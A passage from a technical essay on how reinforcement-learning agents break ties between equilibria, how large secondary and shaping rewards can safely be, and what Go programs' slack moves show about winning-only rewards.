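where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and their odds are the same as in the reference. Developers of language models use this formula with an earlier version of the model as the reference.

With a uniform reference, the penalty amounts to a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, use this version for a player with fixed beliefs about its opponents. They replace r with a Q-value that includes future entropy bonuses. The player has exactly one optimal policy, even when its actions are tied. Gladiator 3 would attack each opponent half the time.

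Choosing actions at temperature τ can lose up to τ ln n of primary reward per decision among n actions. In the near tie where attacking 4 was worth −0.996 and attacking 5 was worth −1, player 3 chooses the better attack only 60% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, and 98% of the time at 0.001.

Splitting probability evenly among winning sequences of actions can split it unevenly between first actions. Suppose A and B are each followed by four possible continuations, and the agent picks the continuation. One continuation wins after A, and three win after B. An agent that continues correctly wins either way, so A and B are tied. But with a uniform reference over the eight sequences, each of the four winning sequences gets the same probability, so at low temperatures the odds of A to B are 1 to 3. Lowering the temperature further doesn't change this, because the extra entropy makes B worth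 about τ ln 3 more than A, and the formula divides that difference by τ.

*Policy mirror descent* reaches the same odds without a permanent penalty. Each update multiplies π(a) by exp(ηQ(a)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Tied actions get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. With values (1, 1, 0), a policy that starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) tends to (0.67, 0.33, 0), whereas the softmax gradient takes it to (1, 0, 0). A uniform start leads to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the highest entropy of any optimal policy.

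The argument for A and B is slightly longer. Let s be the sum of all step sizes so far, and let W_A be the sum of exp(s × reward) over the four continuations after A. Once A has been chosen, each continuation has probability exp(s × reward)/W_A, so the average reward after A is the rate at which ln W_A grows with s. With small steps, the weight on A therefore grows in proportion to W_A. The odds of A to B are W_A to W_B, which again tend to 1 to 3. This calculation assumes a uniform start, exact Q-values and no chance moves. It would not hold if other players were learning at the same time, because their changes would alter the rewards.

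### An indifferent player in a network

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, simulated a game in which an indifferent player decides how much its neighbours get. The players stand in a line and each choose heads or tails. Each gets +1 for matching the next player and +1 for differing from the previous player, with −1 for each of these it fails to do. A dummy player at the front always shows heads, and one at the back always shows tails.

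With three players between the dummies, there are infinitely many equilibria, in which players 1 and 3 show tails and player 2 can do anything. If player 2 shows heads, it gains a point for differing from player 1 and loses one for not matching player 3. Tails does the reverse, so player 2 gets 0 either way. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 gets 2 − 2q and player 3 gets 2q, so player 2 decides how they split 2 points.

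The players learn by a smoothed form of Q-learning. The probability x_i of action i changes at the rate

x_i [r_i − r̄ − T(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)]

where r_i is the action's expected reward, r̄ is the player's average reward and T is its exploration rate. The first part, r_i − r̄, favours actions that do better than average, and the part with T pulls the probabilities towards equality. For player 2 at a tie, only the pull remains. The logarithm of its odds between heads and tails then shrinks towards zero at the rate T, and without exploration it does not move at all.

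Leonardos and colleagues ran a seven-player version of the game 100 times. Without exploration, the odd-numbered players always settled on tails, and the even-numbered players settled on a different arbitrary mixture of heads and tails each time. When only players 1 to 3 explored, the mixtures of players 4 and 6 still varied from run to run. When all seven explored, every run reached the same outcome.

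Their theorem guarantees this last result for networks of two-player games in which the players' rewards, multiplied by suitable positive weights, sum to zero. Every player must explore at a fixed positive rate and start with some chance of taking each action. Learning then converges to a single *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player's action probabilities follow the regularised formula with a uniform reference and temperature T. The theorem describes smooth learning from expected rewards, without sampling noise.

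It also does not settle what happens when exploration falls to zero. Leonardos and colleagues tried this 50 times with three players, using schedules that either started with high exploration or raised it midway before lowering it. Player 2 ended close to one half, and players 1 and 3 got nearly equal shares. At fixed exploration rates, the split can be less even, because player 2 reacts to its neighbours' occasional heads. With T = 1 for players 1 and 2 and T = 0.5 for player 3, the formula gives a q of about 0.44, which favours player 1.

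The even split comes from exploration, not fairness. Exploration pushes player 2 towards using its actions equally, and player 2 has one action that helps player 1 and one that helps player 3. If it had two actions that showed heads and one that showed tails, exploration would lead it to show heads two thirds of the time, giving player 3 about 1.33 and player 1 about 0.67.

### Designing the mistakes

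Exploration can also select between strict equilibria, where no player is indifferent. If players occasionally make mistakes, play sometimes jumps from one equilibrium to another, and some equilibria are harder to leave than others. An outcome is *stochastically stable* if play spends a positive share of its time there in the limit as the mistake rate approaches zero.

In *log-linear learning*, one randomly chosen player at a time picks a new action, and each action's probability is proportional to ε^(−reward), where ε is a small number. At ε = 0.01, an action with a reward 1 higher is 100 times as likely. In *potential games*, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the reward of any player who switches alone. Players who use log-linear learning in these games spend nearly all their time, in the long run, where the potential is highest.

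The outcome with the highest potential need not be the one the players prefer. In the stag hunt, when both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hares alone loses 1. When both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag alone loses 2. Both hunting hares therefore has a potential 1 higher than both hunting the stag. At ε = 0.01, the hunters spend 100 times as long both hunting hares as both hunting the stag, even though hares give each of them 2 and the stag gives each of them 4.

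Other rules select better outcomes. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which each player is either content or discontent. Content players nearly always repeat their last action, and discontent ones choose at random. After a change, a player becomes content with probability ε^(1 − reward), with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 for the stag and 0.5 for hares, hunters always become content with the stag, but at ε = 0.01 they become content with hares only 10% of the time. In the long run, this rule selects the outcome with the largest total reward, which may not be an equilibrium.

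Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to *Markov games*, in which players' actions also change the state. Their program learns Q-values and applies the chosen rule to them in each state, as if that state were a separate one-shot game. The extension covers games with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that mistakes can eventually lead from any configuration to any other, and that the probability of each change shrinks like a power of ε. The content-or-discontent rule also requires that every group smaller than the full set of players can affect at least one player outside it.

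Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, make each player's exploration depend on its expected reward. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a softmax response to it for many rounds. The player then sometimes runs a statistical test of whether the others' actions fit the belief. If the belief fails, the player picks a new one at random. If it passes, the player still picks a new one at random with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is small, u is the player's expected reward and f is an increasing function, so players with lower expected rewards explore more.

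If f(u) = u and ξ = 0.1, a hunter getting 2 from hares explores after 1% of successful tests, and a hunter getting 4 from the stag explores after 0.01%. An equilibrium lasts only until its least satisfied player explores. Yang and Wu prove that as ξ shrinks, play concentrates on approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(u) is as high as possible, which in the stag hunt means hunting the stag.

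The choice of f can favour a particular player. In the Battle of the Sexes, the worse-off spouse gets 2 in both pure equilibria, so using f(u) = u for both spouses doesn't decide between them. If the husband uses f(u) = u/2 instead, the lower value is 1 at the opera and 1.5 at the football, so the couple ends up at the football, which he prefers.

The result covers any game with finitely many players and actions, but the players must hold their strategies fixed during each testing period. The periods must be long enough to make test errors very rare, and the temperature and the test's tolerance must be small. Wang and Wu extend the result to Markov games that go on indefinitely and in which players see noisy signals instead of actions. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other and that the signals distinguish between any two opposing policies. Each player must have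 an available belief that conflicts with how the others play and leads the player to act in a way that conflicts with the others' beliefs. The players must know the game's rules and payoffs, and must start and end their testing periods together.

None of these criteria helps to choose between gladiators 4 and 5. As before, the total and the lowest reward are the same whichever one player 3 attacks. The potential is also the same, because player 3's own reward never changes. The assumptions fail too, because players 4 and 5 have no actions that could affect or surprise player 3. In the hypothesis-testing rule, player 3's softmax response gives both targets equal probability whatever player 3 believes.

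### When selection leads to collusion

An outcome that benefits the players may harm everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their result to *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16, which is an equilibrium of a single round. If each produces only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, but either firm could earn 20 by producing 4 if the other still produced 3.

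Firms that remember past output can sustain the higher profit. Each produces 3, and if either firm cheats, both produce 4 for the next two rounds. A cheater gains 2 once but loses 2 in each of those two rounds, so patient firms don't cheat. Always producing 4 is also an equilibrium, but each firm earns less, and the learning rule favours equilibria in which the worst-off firm does best.

Wang and Wu prove that under certain conditions every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, meaning that the firms' lowest profit is above their lowest profit in the one-round equilibrium. The theorem requires that some combination of outputs give every firm more profit than that equilibrium does. The firms must be patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each firm's output accurately enough. They must all use the same f, and someone must choose suitable values for the temperature, tolerance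 and other learning settings. If the firms also have identical costs, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible when all firms produce the same amount. The firms collude without ever aiming at joint profit, but the theorem concerns a rule in which exploration falls as profit rises, so it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learners would collude.

### Step sizes and anticipation

The size of each update can affect which equilibrium agents learn, even when exploration stays the same. Martucci and colleagues study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their agents remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For some combinations of payoffs, patience and exploration, there are two equilibria. Both agents always defect in one, and in the other they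 cooperate as long as both cooperated in the previous round.

Suppose the two agents start with different strategies from this pair. Each would do better by adopting the other's, so the outcome depends on who switches first. If agents replace their old estimates completely, each outcome is equally likely. If they adjust their estimates gradually, the agent with more to gain from switching tends to switch first. When the pull towards cooperation is twice as strong as the pull towards defection, the agents end up cooperating from three quarters of such starts.

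The cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction is one quarter of all starting points with complete replacement. With gradual updates, it can be anything from 1/16 to 3/4 depending on the payoffs, so smaller steps can favour either equilibrium. Martucci and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium if agents collect enough data between updates and if every set of strategies can be turned into an equilibrium through a series of improvements by one player at a time.

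An agent can also account for how its behaviour will change what others learn. Suppose both hunters choose the stag 60% of the time, which is below the threshold of two thirds. If hunter 1 chooses the stag slightly more often, its reward falls at a rate of 0.2, so ordinary policy gradient moves it towards hares. But the change also makes the stag more attractive to hunter 2. If hunter 2 then takes one softmax gradient step of size η, its response raises hunter 1's reward at a rate of about 0.97η. When η is above about 0.21, this gain outweighs the loss, so accounting for it moves hunter 1 towards the stag.

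*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind that looks several updates ahead. On a grid of 441 starting points in a stag hunt, the share that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 8% to 37% of 100 runs. Accounting only for the agent's own future learning gave no improvement in either game, so the gain came from anticipating the other player. Ordinary policy gradient with steps of matching size reached only 27.2% in the stag hunt, so larger updates do not explain the gain.

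The theory behind the method requires the anticipation term to point towards the desired equilibrium when learning is near it. Whether it does depends on the game. Designers also need to phase the term out once learning is close enough, because otherwise it shifts the point where learning stops. Finally, every small departure from the desired equilibrium must produce a push back towards it, which rules out exact ties. In the gladiator game, player 3's gradient is zero whatever the others do, so the method has no gradient to use.

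With neural networks, the benefit was much less clear. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each method 25 times on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Anticipating the other player gave an average score of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for the standard method, but one run that scored 117 accounted for nearly all of the 4.77. The median score was zero for every method.

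## How small a secondary reward must be

The bonus of 0.01 for gladiator 3 did no harm because he was going to lose anyway. Most agents also have options worse than the tied ones, and too large a secondary reward can give one of those the highest total reward. Designers usually multiply the secondary reward by a weight w and add it to the primary reward, so they need to know how large w can be without causing this.

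### A bound on the weight

Suppose an agent has finitely many policies to choose from. Let J_1(π) be the expected primary return of policy π and J_2(π) its expected secondary return, so that the agent maximises

J_1(π) + w J_2(π)

Let g be the primary gap, and let R be the range of the secondary return (its highest value minus its lowest). If w is positive and below g/R, the agent picks the policy with the highest J_2 among those with the highest J_1. This is called the *lexicographic* optimum, after dictionaries, which order words by the second letter only when the first letters match.

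A policy that is best on the primary reward leads any policy that isn't by at least g in J_1. The other policy can lead by at most R in J_2, which makes up at most wR of that gap, and wR is less than g. So a policy that gives up primary reward always has a lower total. The policies that are best on the primary reward all have the same J_1, so the ranking among them depends only on J_2.

In the table below, the agent gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the secondary return ranges from 0 to 10. The secondary return might be the margin of victory, for which the Go program KataGo receives a small bonus.

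| Policy | Chance of winning | Secondary return | Total at w = 0.001 | Total at w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 3 | 0.903 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.90 | 7 | 0.907 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.88 | 10 | 0.890 | 0.98 |

The gap is 0.02 and the range is 10, so the weight must be below 0.002. At 0.001 the agent correctly picks B, but at 0.01 it picks C and wins less often. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the tied policies earn 0 and C earns 10. Here C earns only 3 more than B, so any weight up to about 0.0066 would have worked, but the designer could only rely on that if they knew the secondary returns.

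The bound also holds for a single agent that chooses at random, even though the difference between two random policies can be arbitrarily small. An agent that plays B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time gets 99% of B's total plus 1% of C's total. This is less than B's total whenever C's total is lower than B's.

R is the range of the whole return, which can be much larger than a single reward. With a bonus of 0.01 per move, an agent that can stretch a game to 1,000 moves can collect 10. If games can go on forever and rewards aren't discounted, R is infinite and no positive weight is small enough.

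Comparing whole policies can also make the limit look much stricter than it is. Suppose a position comes up in one game in a million, and a blunder there lowers the chance of winning from 1 to 0.5. Averaged over all games, the blunder lowers the chance of winning by only 0.0000005, so two policies that differ only in that position are almost tied. But the agent also collects any secondary reward for the blunder in only one game in a million, so the relevant gap is the one from that position onward, which is 0.5, and any weight below 0.05 prevents the blunder. In general, the weight w is small enough if w times the range of the remaining secondary return is less than the smallest positive gap between actions in any position.

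### Near ties and estimation error

Designers rarely know that smallest gap. If the difference must be twice its standard error, telling a 90% chance of winning from an 88% chance takes about 2,000 games with each policy, and telling 90.0% from 89.8% takes about 180,000. No number of games can show that two policies are exactly tied, because there might still be a gap too small to detect.

Making the weight very small is safe, but the agent then has trouble learning from the secondary reward. At w = 0.001, policies A and B differ by 0.004 in total reward, while the result of a single game varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. By the same criterion, an agent that sees only the total needs about 45,000 games with each policy to detect the difference. If it recorded the secondary return separately, and that return had a standard deviation of 3, it would need only five games with each.

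### Learning the two rewards separately

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes algorithms that never add the rewards together. The simpler kind keeps a separate table of Q-values for each reward. In each state, the agent first finds the actions whose primary value is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it keeps the actions whose secondary value is within τ of the best, and picks one at random. If gladiator 3's secondary reward were 1 for a win by player 4, he would always attack 5, apart from occasional exploration. Multiplying that reward by 1,000 would not change his choice.

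The tolerance τ is included because the estimated values of tied actions are rarely exactly equal. Without it, noise in the primary estimates would break nearly every tie before the agent looked at the secondary estimates. An algorithm Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published in 1998 has this weakness because it is the special case where τ = 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to the lexicographic optimum when there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. The tolerance must be positive and smaller than any difference between the values of two actions, which presumably means any nonzero difference, since the condition as printed excludes exact ties. They call this last condition quite strong, because nobody can generally work out the limit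 in advance. The designer must choose a safe tolerance instead of a safe weight, and both depend on the same unknown gap between action values.

They also bound the loss when the tolerance τ is too large. In the long run the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) of primary return, because it can give up τ at every step, with later losses discounted. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1, so an agent with a tolerance that looks negligible for one move can lose a tenth of a win over a game.

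The second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It first maximises the primary objective, and then maximises the secondary one subject to the primary staying within τ of the level it reached. To enforce this, the agent maximises

J_2 + λ(J_1 − k + τ)

where k is the level reached and λ is a multiplier that the algorithm raises whenever J_1 falls below k − τ. Dividing by λ shows that the secondary reward has a weight of 1/λ relative to the primary one. The algorithm is thus searching for a small enough weight while it learns, which spares the designer from guessing it.

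In their experiments, the first objective was to avoid a safety cost and the second was to do a task well. One task was to cross a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. Two policy-based versions were about as safe as two of the three rival methods and collected the most reward. A version with Q-values was the safest but collected no reward. Small errors in its estimates of the cost may have kept it from reaching the second objective.

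Another task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. All the methods crashed about as often as a driver choosing actions at random, but got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully, since the agent at least improves on its second objective. The same behavior could be a problem with terminal rewards. An agent that has never won has seen the same primary reward for everything it has tried, so all its actions look tied, and it may learn to pursue the secondary reward instead of exploring for a win.

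### Thresholds and postponed wins

Sometimes a designer wants the primary objective to be good enough rather than as good as possible. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes", which is a threshold, with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", which is a slack. A thresholded order deliberately creates ties by treating all values above the threshold as equal.

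Ordinary Q-learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which says that the value of an action is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

This works only if the best action in a state doesn't depend on anything outside that state and its future. A threshold on the chance of winning can violate that condition. Suppose a player wants at least a 75% chance of winning and, beyond that, as much style as possible. A coin flip leads either to position A, where the player is certain to win, or to position B, where a safe move wins 80% of the time and a stylish one wins 50% of the time. The stylish move gives an overall chance of 75%, which is enough. If A gave only a 70% chance of winning, the stylish move would give 60% overall, and the player would need the safe one. The best move in B therefore depends on the chance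 of winning from A, even though the game can no longer reach A.

The same happens when rewards arrive along the way, because how much more reward an agent needs depends on how much it has already collected. Tercan and Prabhu found another failure that affects purely terminal rewards. In their maze, the primary reward comes only at the goal, and the secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting and a threshold equal to the full reward, only the last step before the goal reaches the threshold, so the agent ignores the bad tiles everywhere else. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold because the agent could always go to the goal later, so it never has a reason to go there.

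This trap can occur without a threshold, as in the five cells in a column with a reward of 1 at the bottom exit. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle can step up without lowering its primary value. If it breaks ties in favour of staying in the column, it steps up and down forever and never collects the 1, even though each choice is a tie. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues avoids this by requiring either that the discount factor be below 1 or that every policy eventually end the episode.

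Tercan and Prabhu's alternative is a policy-gradient method that improves the most important objective still below its threshold, adjusting each step to avoid lowering the objectives already satisfied. In the maze with the reward at the goal, it found a policy with 90% success in 4 of 10 runs. In a second maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, it did so in 7 of 10. It is unreliable, but better than a method that cannot reach the goal at all.

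### Discounting as a secondary reward

Discounting prevents endless postponement by making the agent prefer speed. That preference is also a secondary reward, and like any other, it can override the primary objective.

If an agent gets 1 for a win and discounts by 0.99 per move, delaying a win by four moves multiplies its value by 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The agent will therefore give up about 4% of its winning chance to finish four moves sooner. For example, a certain win in 30 moves is worth 0.740, while a 97% chance of winning in 26 moves is worth 0.747, so the agent chooses the second option and loses three games in a hundred that it could have won.

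With a reward of −1 for losing, the agent gives up only about 2%, because a quick loss is now also worse than a slow one. But the penalty also makes a kingmaker, who is sure to lose, prefer to lose later. Between two losing moves, it picks the one that leads to the longer game, which benefits the opponent who wins longer games. The gladiators avoided this only because both of their contests took two fights.

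The discount factor γ has a bound similar to the one on the weight. Suppose again that the best policy wins 90% of the time and the next best 88%, and that the second could finish up to 50 moves sooner. The agent prefers the first policy if 0.90 × γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.88, which requires a γ above about 0.9996. At γ = 0.99, the second policy would score far higher, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

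Some added rewards are safe at any size. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A chess programmer might set Φ to the agent's lead in material, so that the agent gets a reward for capturing a queen long before the game ends. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

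[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every term in between is added once and subtracted once, so if the potential is zero at all terminal states, only −Φ(s_0) is left. The agent can't change that because the episode has already started in s_0. The same argument from any later state s shows that shaping lowers the Q-values of all its actions by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best and tied actions stay tied. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an agent can't gain by going around a loop, because it loses any rewards it collects on one part of the loop over the rest of it.

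Potential-based shaping therefore cannot break a tie in final values. Suppose a designer gives a potential of 0.01 to the state in which gladiator 5 is down to strength 2, and zero to all others. At γ = 1, player 3 gets 0.01 for attacking 5, and then −0.01 when the second fight ends the game. These cancel, so attacking either opponent is still worth −1.

Player 3 receives the −0.01 only if he stays in the game after he dies. If the program ends his episode at his death, the state with potential 0.01 is terminal for him and he keeps the bonus, which breaks the tie in favour of attacking 5. A nonzero potential at a terminal state changes the terminal reward by γ^T Φ(s_T), so the designer has to keep it small enough, as with any other bonus. If a programmer shapes chess by material and forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent is rewarded for winning with as many pieces as possible,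 and may prefer a draw with many pieces to a win with few.

The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the learner. The experiments in *SAT-MARL* (2020) mostly used 0.95 for learning and 1 for shaping. The terms then no longer cancel, and the agent in effect keeps 5% of the potential of each state it passes through, with later states discounted. In the gladiator game it would get 0.01 after the first fight and lose 0.0095 after the second, leaving 0.0005, which is enough to break the tie. *SAT-MARL* reports that the mismatch made little practical difference in its tests.

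The potential of a state may even change during learning. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) shows that the terms still cancel as long as the potential used on arriving in a state is also the one used on leaving it.

### Same equilibria, different results

Shaping preserves the equilibria of games for the same reason. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) consider one player while holding the other players' strategies fixed. Shaping changes that player's return by a constant whatever it does, so it can't make a change of strategy profitable if it wasn't already. This holds for any number of shaped players, even if each has a different potential.

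Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that if an added reward depends only on the states before and after a move and doesn't have the potential form, it changes the equilibria of some game. Their proof compares a direct route and a detour to the same place. Suppose the added reward is 0.02 higher for the detour, while the primary reward is 0.01 for the direct route and zero for the detour. The player then prefers the direct route without the added reward and the detour with it.

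Under the converse, such a reward can still leave some games unchanged. With a primary reward of 0.5 for the direct route, the same 0.02 would do no harm. So a designer can have a guarantee that holds in all games, but only for rewards that leave every tie in place. A reward that breaks ties needs a size limit that depends on the game.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players learn. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to each initial estimate, and Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to several learners. The initial estimates influence what each agent tries first, and therefore what the other agents experience. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.

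Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe state, which is worth 9, and a risky one. In the risky state, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Matching on a and matching on b are both equilibria. Playing safe is also an equilibrium if the second agent would be so unpredictable in the risky state that the state is worth no more than 9.

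Their helpful potential was 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state and 15 after a match. Agents that match then receive +5, +5 and finally −15. Agents that don't match receive +5, −10 and 0, and those that play safe receive −5 and 0. All three add up to −5, so shaping favours none of them in the end, but the early rewards point towards matching. The unhelpful potential put the 15 after a mismatch instead. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times:

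| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match in 72% of cases |
| Helpful potential | To match in 100% |
| Unhelpful potential | To play safe, and never to match |
| Ordinary bonus of 10 for the risky state and 30 for a mismatch | To mismatch |

Even the unhelpful potential led to an equilibrium of the original game. The ordinary bonus did not, because mismatching now gave a reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe. Potential-based shaping never creates a bad equilibrium, but it can lead agents to the worse of two existing ones. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes a related method as changing the equilibria's basins of attraction, and so the probability of reaching each one.

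A larger experiment is harder to interpret. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated football teams whose potential came from a model that scored how closely an image of the pitch matched a written instruction. A team told to attack took many shots and scored from more of them, while one told to dribble completed many passes. The potential was zero at the end of each match, so it did not change the equilibria. But Ma and colleagues don't show that the teams had reached an equilibrium, and in a game this complex, training may have stopped at different points before reaching one.

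### Rewards that rank outcomes alike

Another way to get the same guarantee is to change the values of outcomes but keep their order. Abboud and Gal (2026) prove in *ARMS* that if two reward functions rank every pair of possible episodes the same way, switching from one to the other leaves each player's best responses, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged. The two functions must also agree on ties, so this kind of reward can't break a tie either.

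The theorem requires that the game involve no chance. The proof also assumes that the other players' actions are predictable, so it doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise. With chance, the best choice depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a loss is worth 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. A certain draw is then better than a gamble with a 40% chance of a win and a 60% chance of a loss. If a draw were worth only 0.1, the order of the three results would be the same, but the gamble would be better.

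This problem doesn't arise when the only outcomes are wins and losses. Any two numbers in the right order can be rescaled to +1 and −1 without changing preferences between gambles, so for undiscounted games without draws, the result extends to chance and mixed strategies. In Abboud and Gal's system, a neural network learns to imitate the original ranking, so even the guarantee for games without chance holds only as far as the network gets the ranking right.

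### Bonuses in games

The bound on the secondary reward's weight comes from comparing one agent's options while everything else stays fixed. In a game, the difference in primary reward between those options depends on what the other players do, and they may respond to the secondary reward.

The limit is easy to find for a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose at least L > 0 by switching alone. If the bonus for any outcome lies between 0 and B, switching can gain a player at most B in bonuses. So if B is less than L, the player still loses by switching, and the equilibrium remains strict. In the stag hunt, L is 2 when both players hunt hares, which is why a bonus of 0.01 for the stag couldn't get them to switch. To move players out of such an equilibrium with payments, someone has to offer more than L, at least until the others have moved too.

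Terminal rewards seldom give this protection. If a game has no chance moves or draws and the players don't randomise, any loser already gets −1 and can't do worse by switching. An equilibrium with a loser is therefore never strict, and a two-player game of this kind always has a loser. In the game with Alice, Bob and Charlie, Bob was losing either way, so a tiny preference could remove the only equilibrium in which nobody randomised.

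Equilibria in which players randomise respond differently again. In matching pennies, let the player who wants the coins to match get an extra 0.2 for showing heads, on top of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, then the first player expects

- (2q − 1) + 0.2 from heads
- 1 − 2q from tails

A player randomises only between options that are tied, so setting the two expected rewards equal gives q = 0.45. The first player's probability of heads has to keep the opponent indifferent, and the opponent's rewards haven't changed, so it stays at 0.50. The bonus for showing heads instead makes the opponent show heads less often, until the recipient's disadvantage from heads exactly cancels the bonus. If the bonus went to the player who wants the coins to differ, the other player's probability of heads would rise to 0.55.

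Even a small bonus changes this equilibrium, though only slightly, because a bonus of b moves q to 0.5 − b/4. Both players still win half the time, and the recipient collects an average of 0.1 in bonuses. But the opponent has learned a strategy that would lose an average of 0.1 per round against a new player who receives no bonus and always shows tails. A designer who trains two programs against each other and gives a bonus to one may therefore make the other easier to exploit.

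*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) also finds that equilibria change continuously with added incentives in potential games, where one function tracks every player's gain from switching strategies. The paper uses ordinary incentives because potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee a better equilibrium. With exact ties, however, the set of equilibria can change abruptly, as when any positive bonus reduces the gladiators' infinitely many equilibria to one.

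In matching pennies, a strictly lexicographic secondary reward works less well than a small bonus, because it leaves the game with no equilibrium. Suppose the first player cares only about winning, but always shows heads when heads and tails are equally likely to win. If the opponent shows heads half the time, the first player shows heads every time, so the opponent should switch to tails. The first player should then show tails, the opponent heads, and so on. The original equilibrium required the first player to randomise when indifferent, which this player won't do. If the first player instead gets a small bonus for heads, the opponent can offset it by showing heads slightly less than half the time, and an equilibrium close to the original survives.

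## Evidence from game-playing programs

In chess and Go, any winning move is good enough for a player who makes no mistakes afterwards. Programs do make mistakes, and one that has given away most of its lead can make fewer of them and still win. Tests of these programs therefore show how much a careless choice between winning moves reduces an imperfect player's chance of winning, which the theorems don't cover.

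### Slack moves in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets extra points, called *komi*, as compensation. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its more general successor, AlphaZero, learned from a reward that depended only on who won, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by 50. Go players noticed that once AlphaGo was ahead, it often made *slack moves*, which gave up points without giving up the win.

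Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace this to the program's estimate of its chance of winning. When the estimate is close to 100%, good and wasteful moves both leave it almost unchanged. The paper cites a book on AlphaGo's games that identifies two wasteful moves in one endgame, based on expert observation rather than measurement. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so the researchers took their measurements from Leela Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaGo's method.

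Leela Zero played White in 200 games of 9×9 Go against a weaker program and won every game. SAI, which Morandin and colleagues built to win by larger margins, won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent. The researchers randomly selected 20 wins by each program and gave the 40 games, with the programs' names removed, to two strong amateur players. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no weak moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and in 18 of SAI's.

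So slack moves are common, at least in Leela Zero, but it still won all 200 games here. SAI's six losses aren't evidence that playing for larger margins is risky. Morandin and colleagues report that their three strongest networks won 97.2% of such games on average when they played only to win, about the same as SAI's 194 out of 200.

SAI also made slack moves when its creators set it to maximise only its winning chance. In a match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength, it won the first game by 2.5 points. It then won with 2 points less komi and again with 4 points less, which suggests it could have won the first game by more. With a 6-point disadvantage, it lost one game and won another.

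### Won endgames that go on too long

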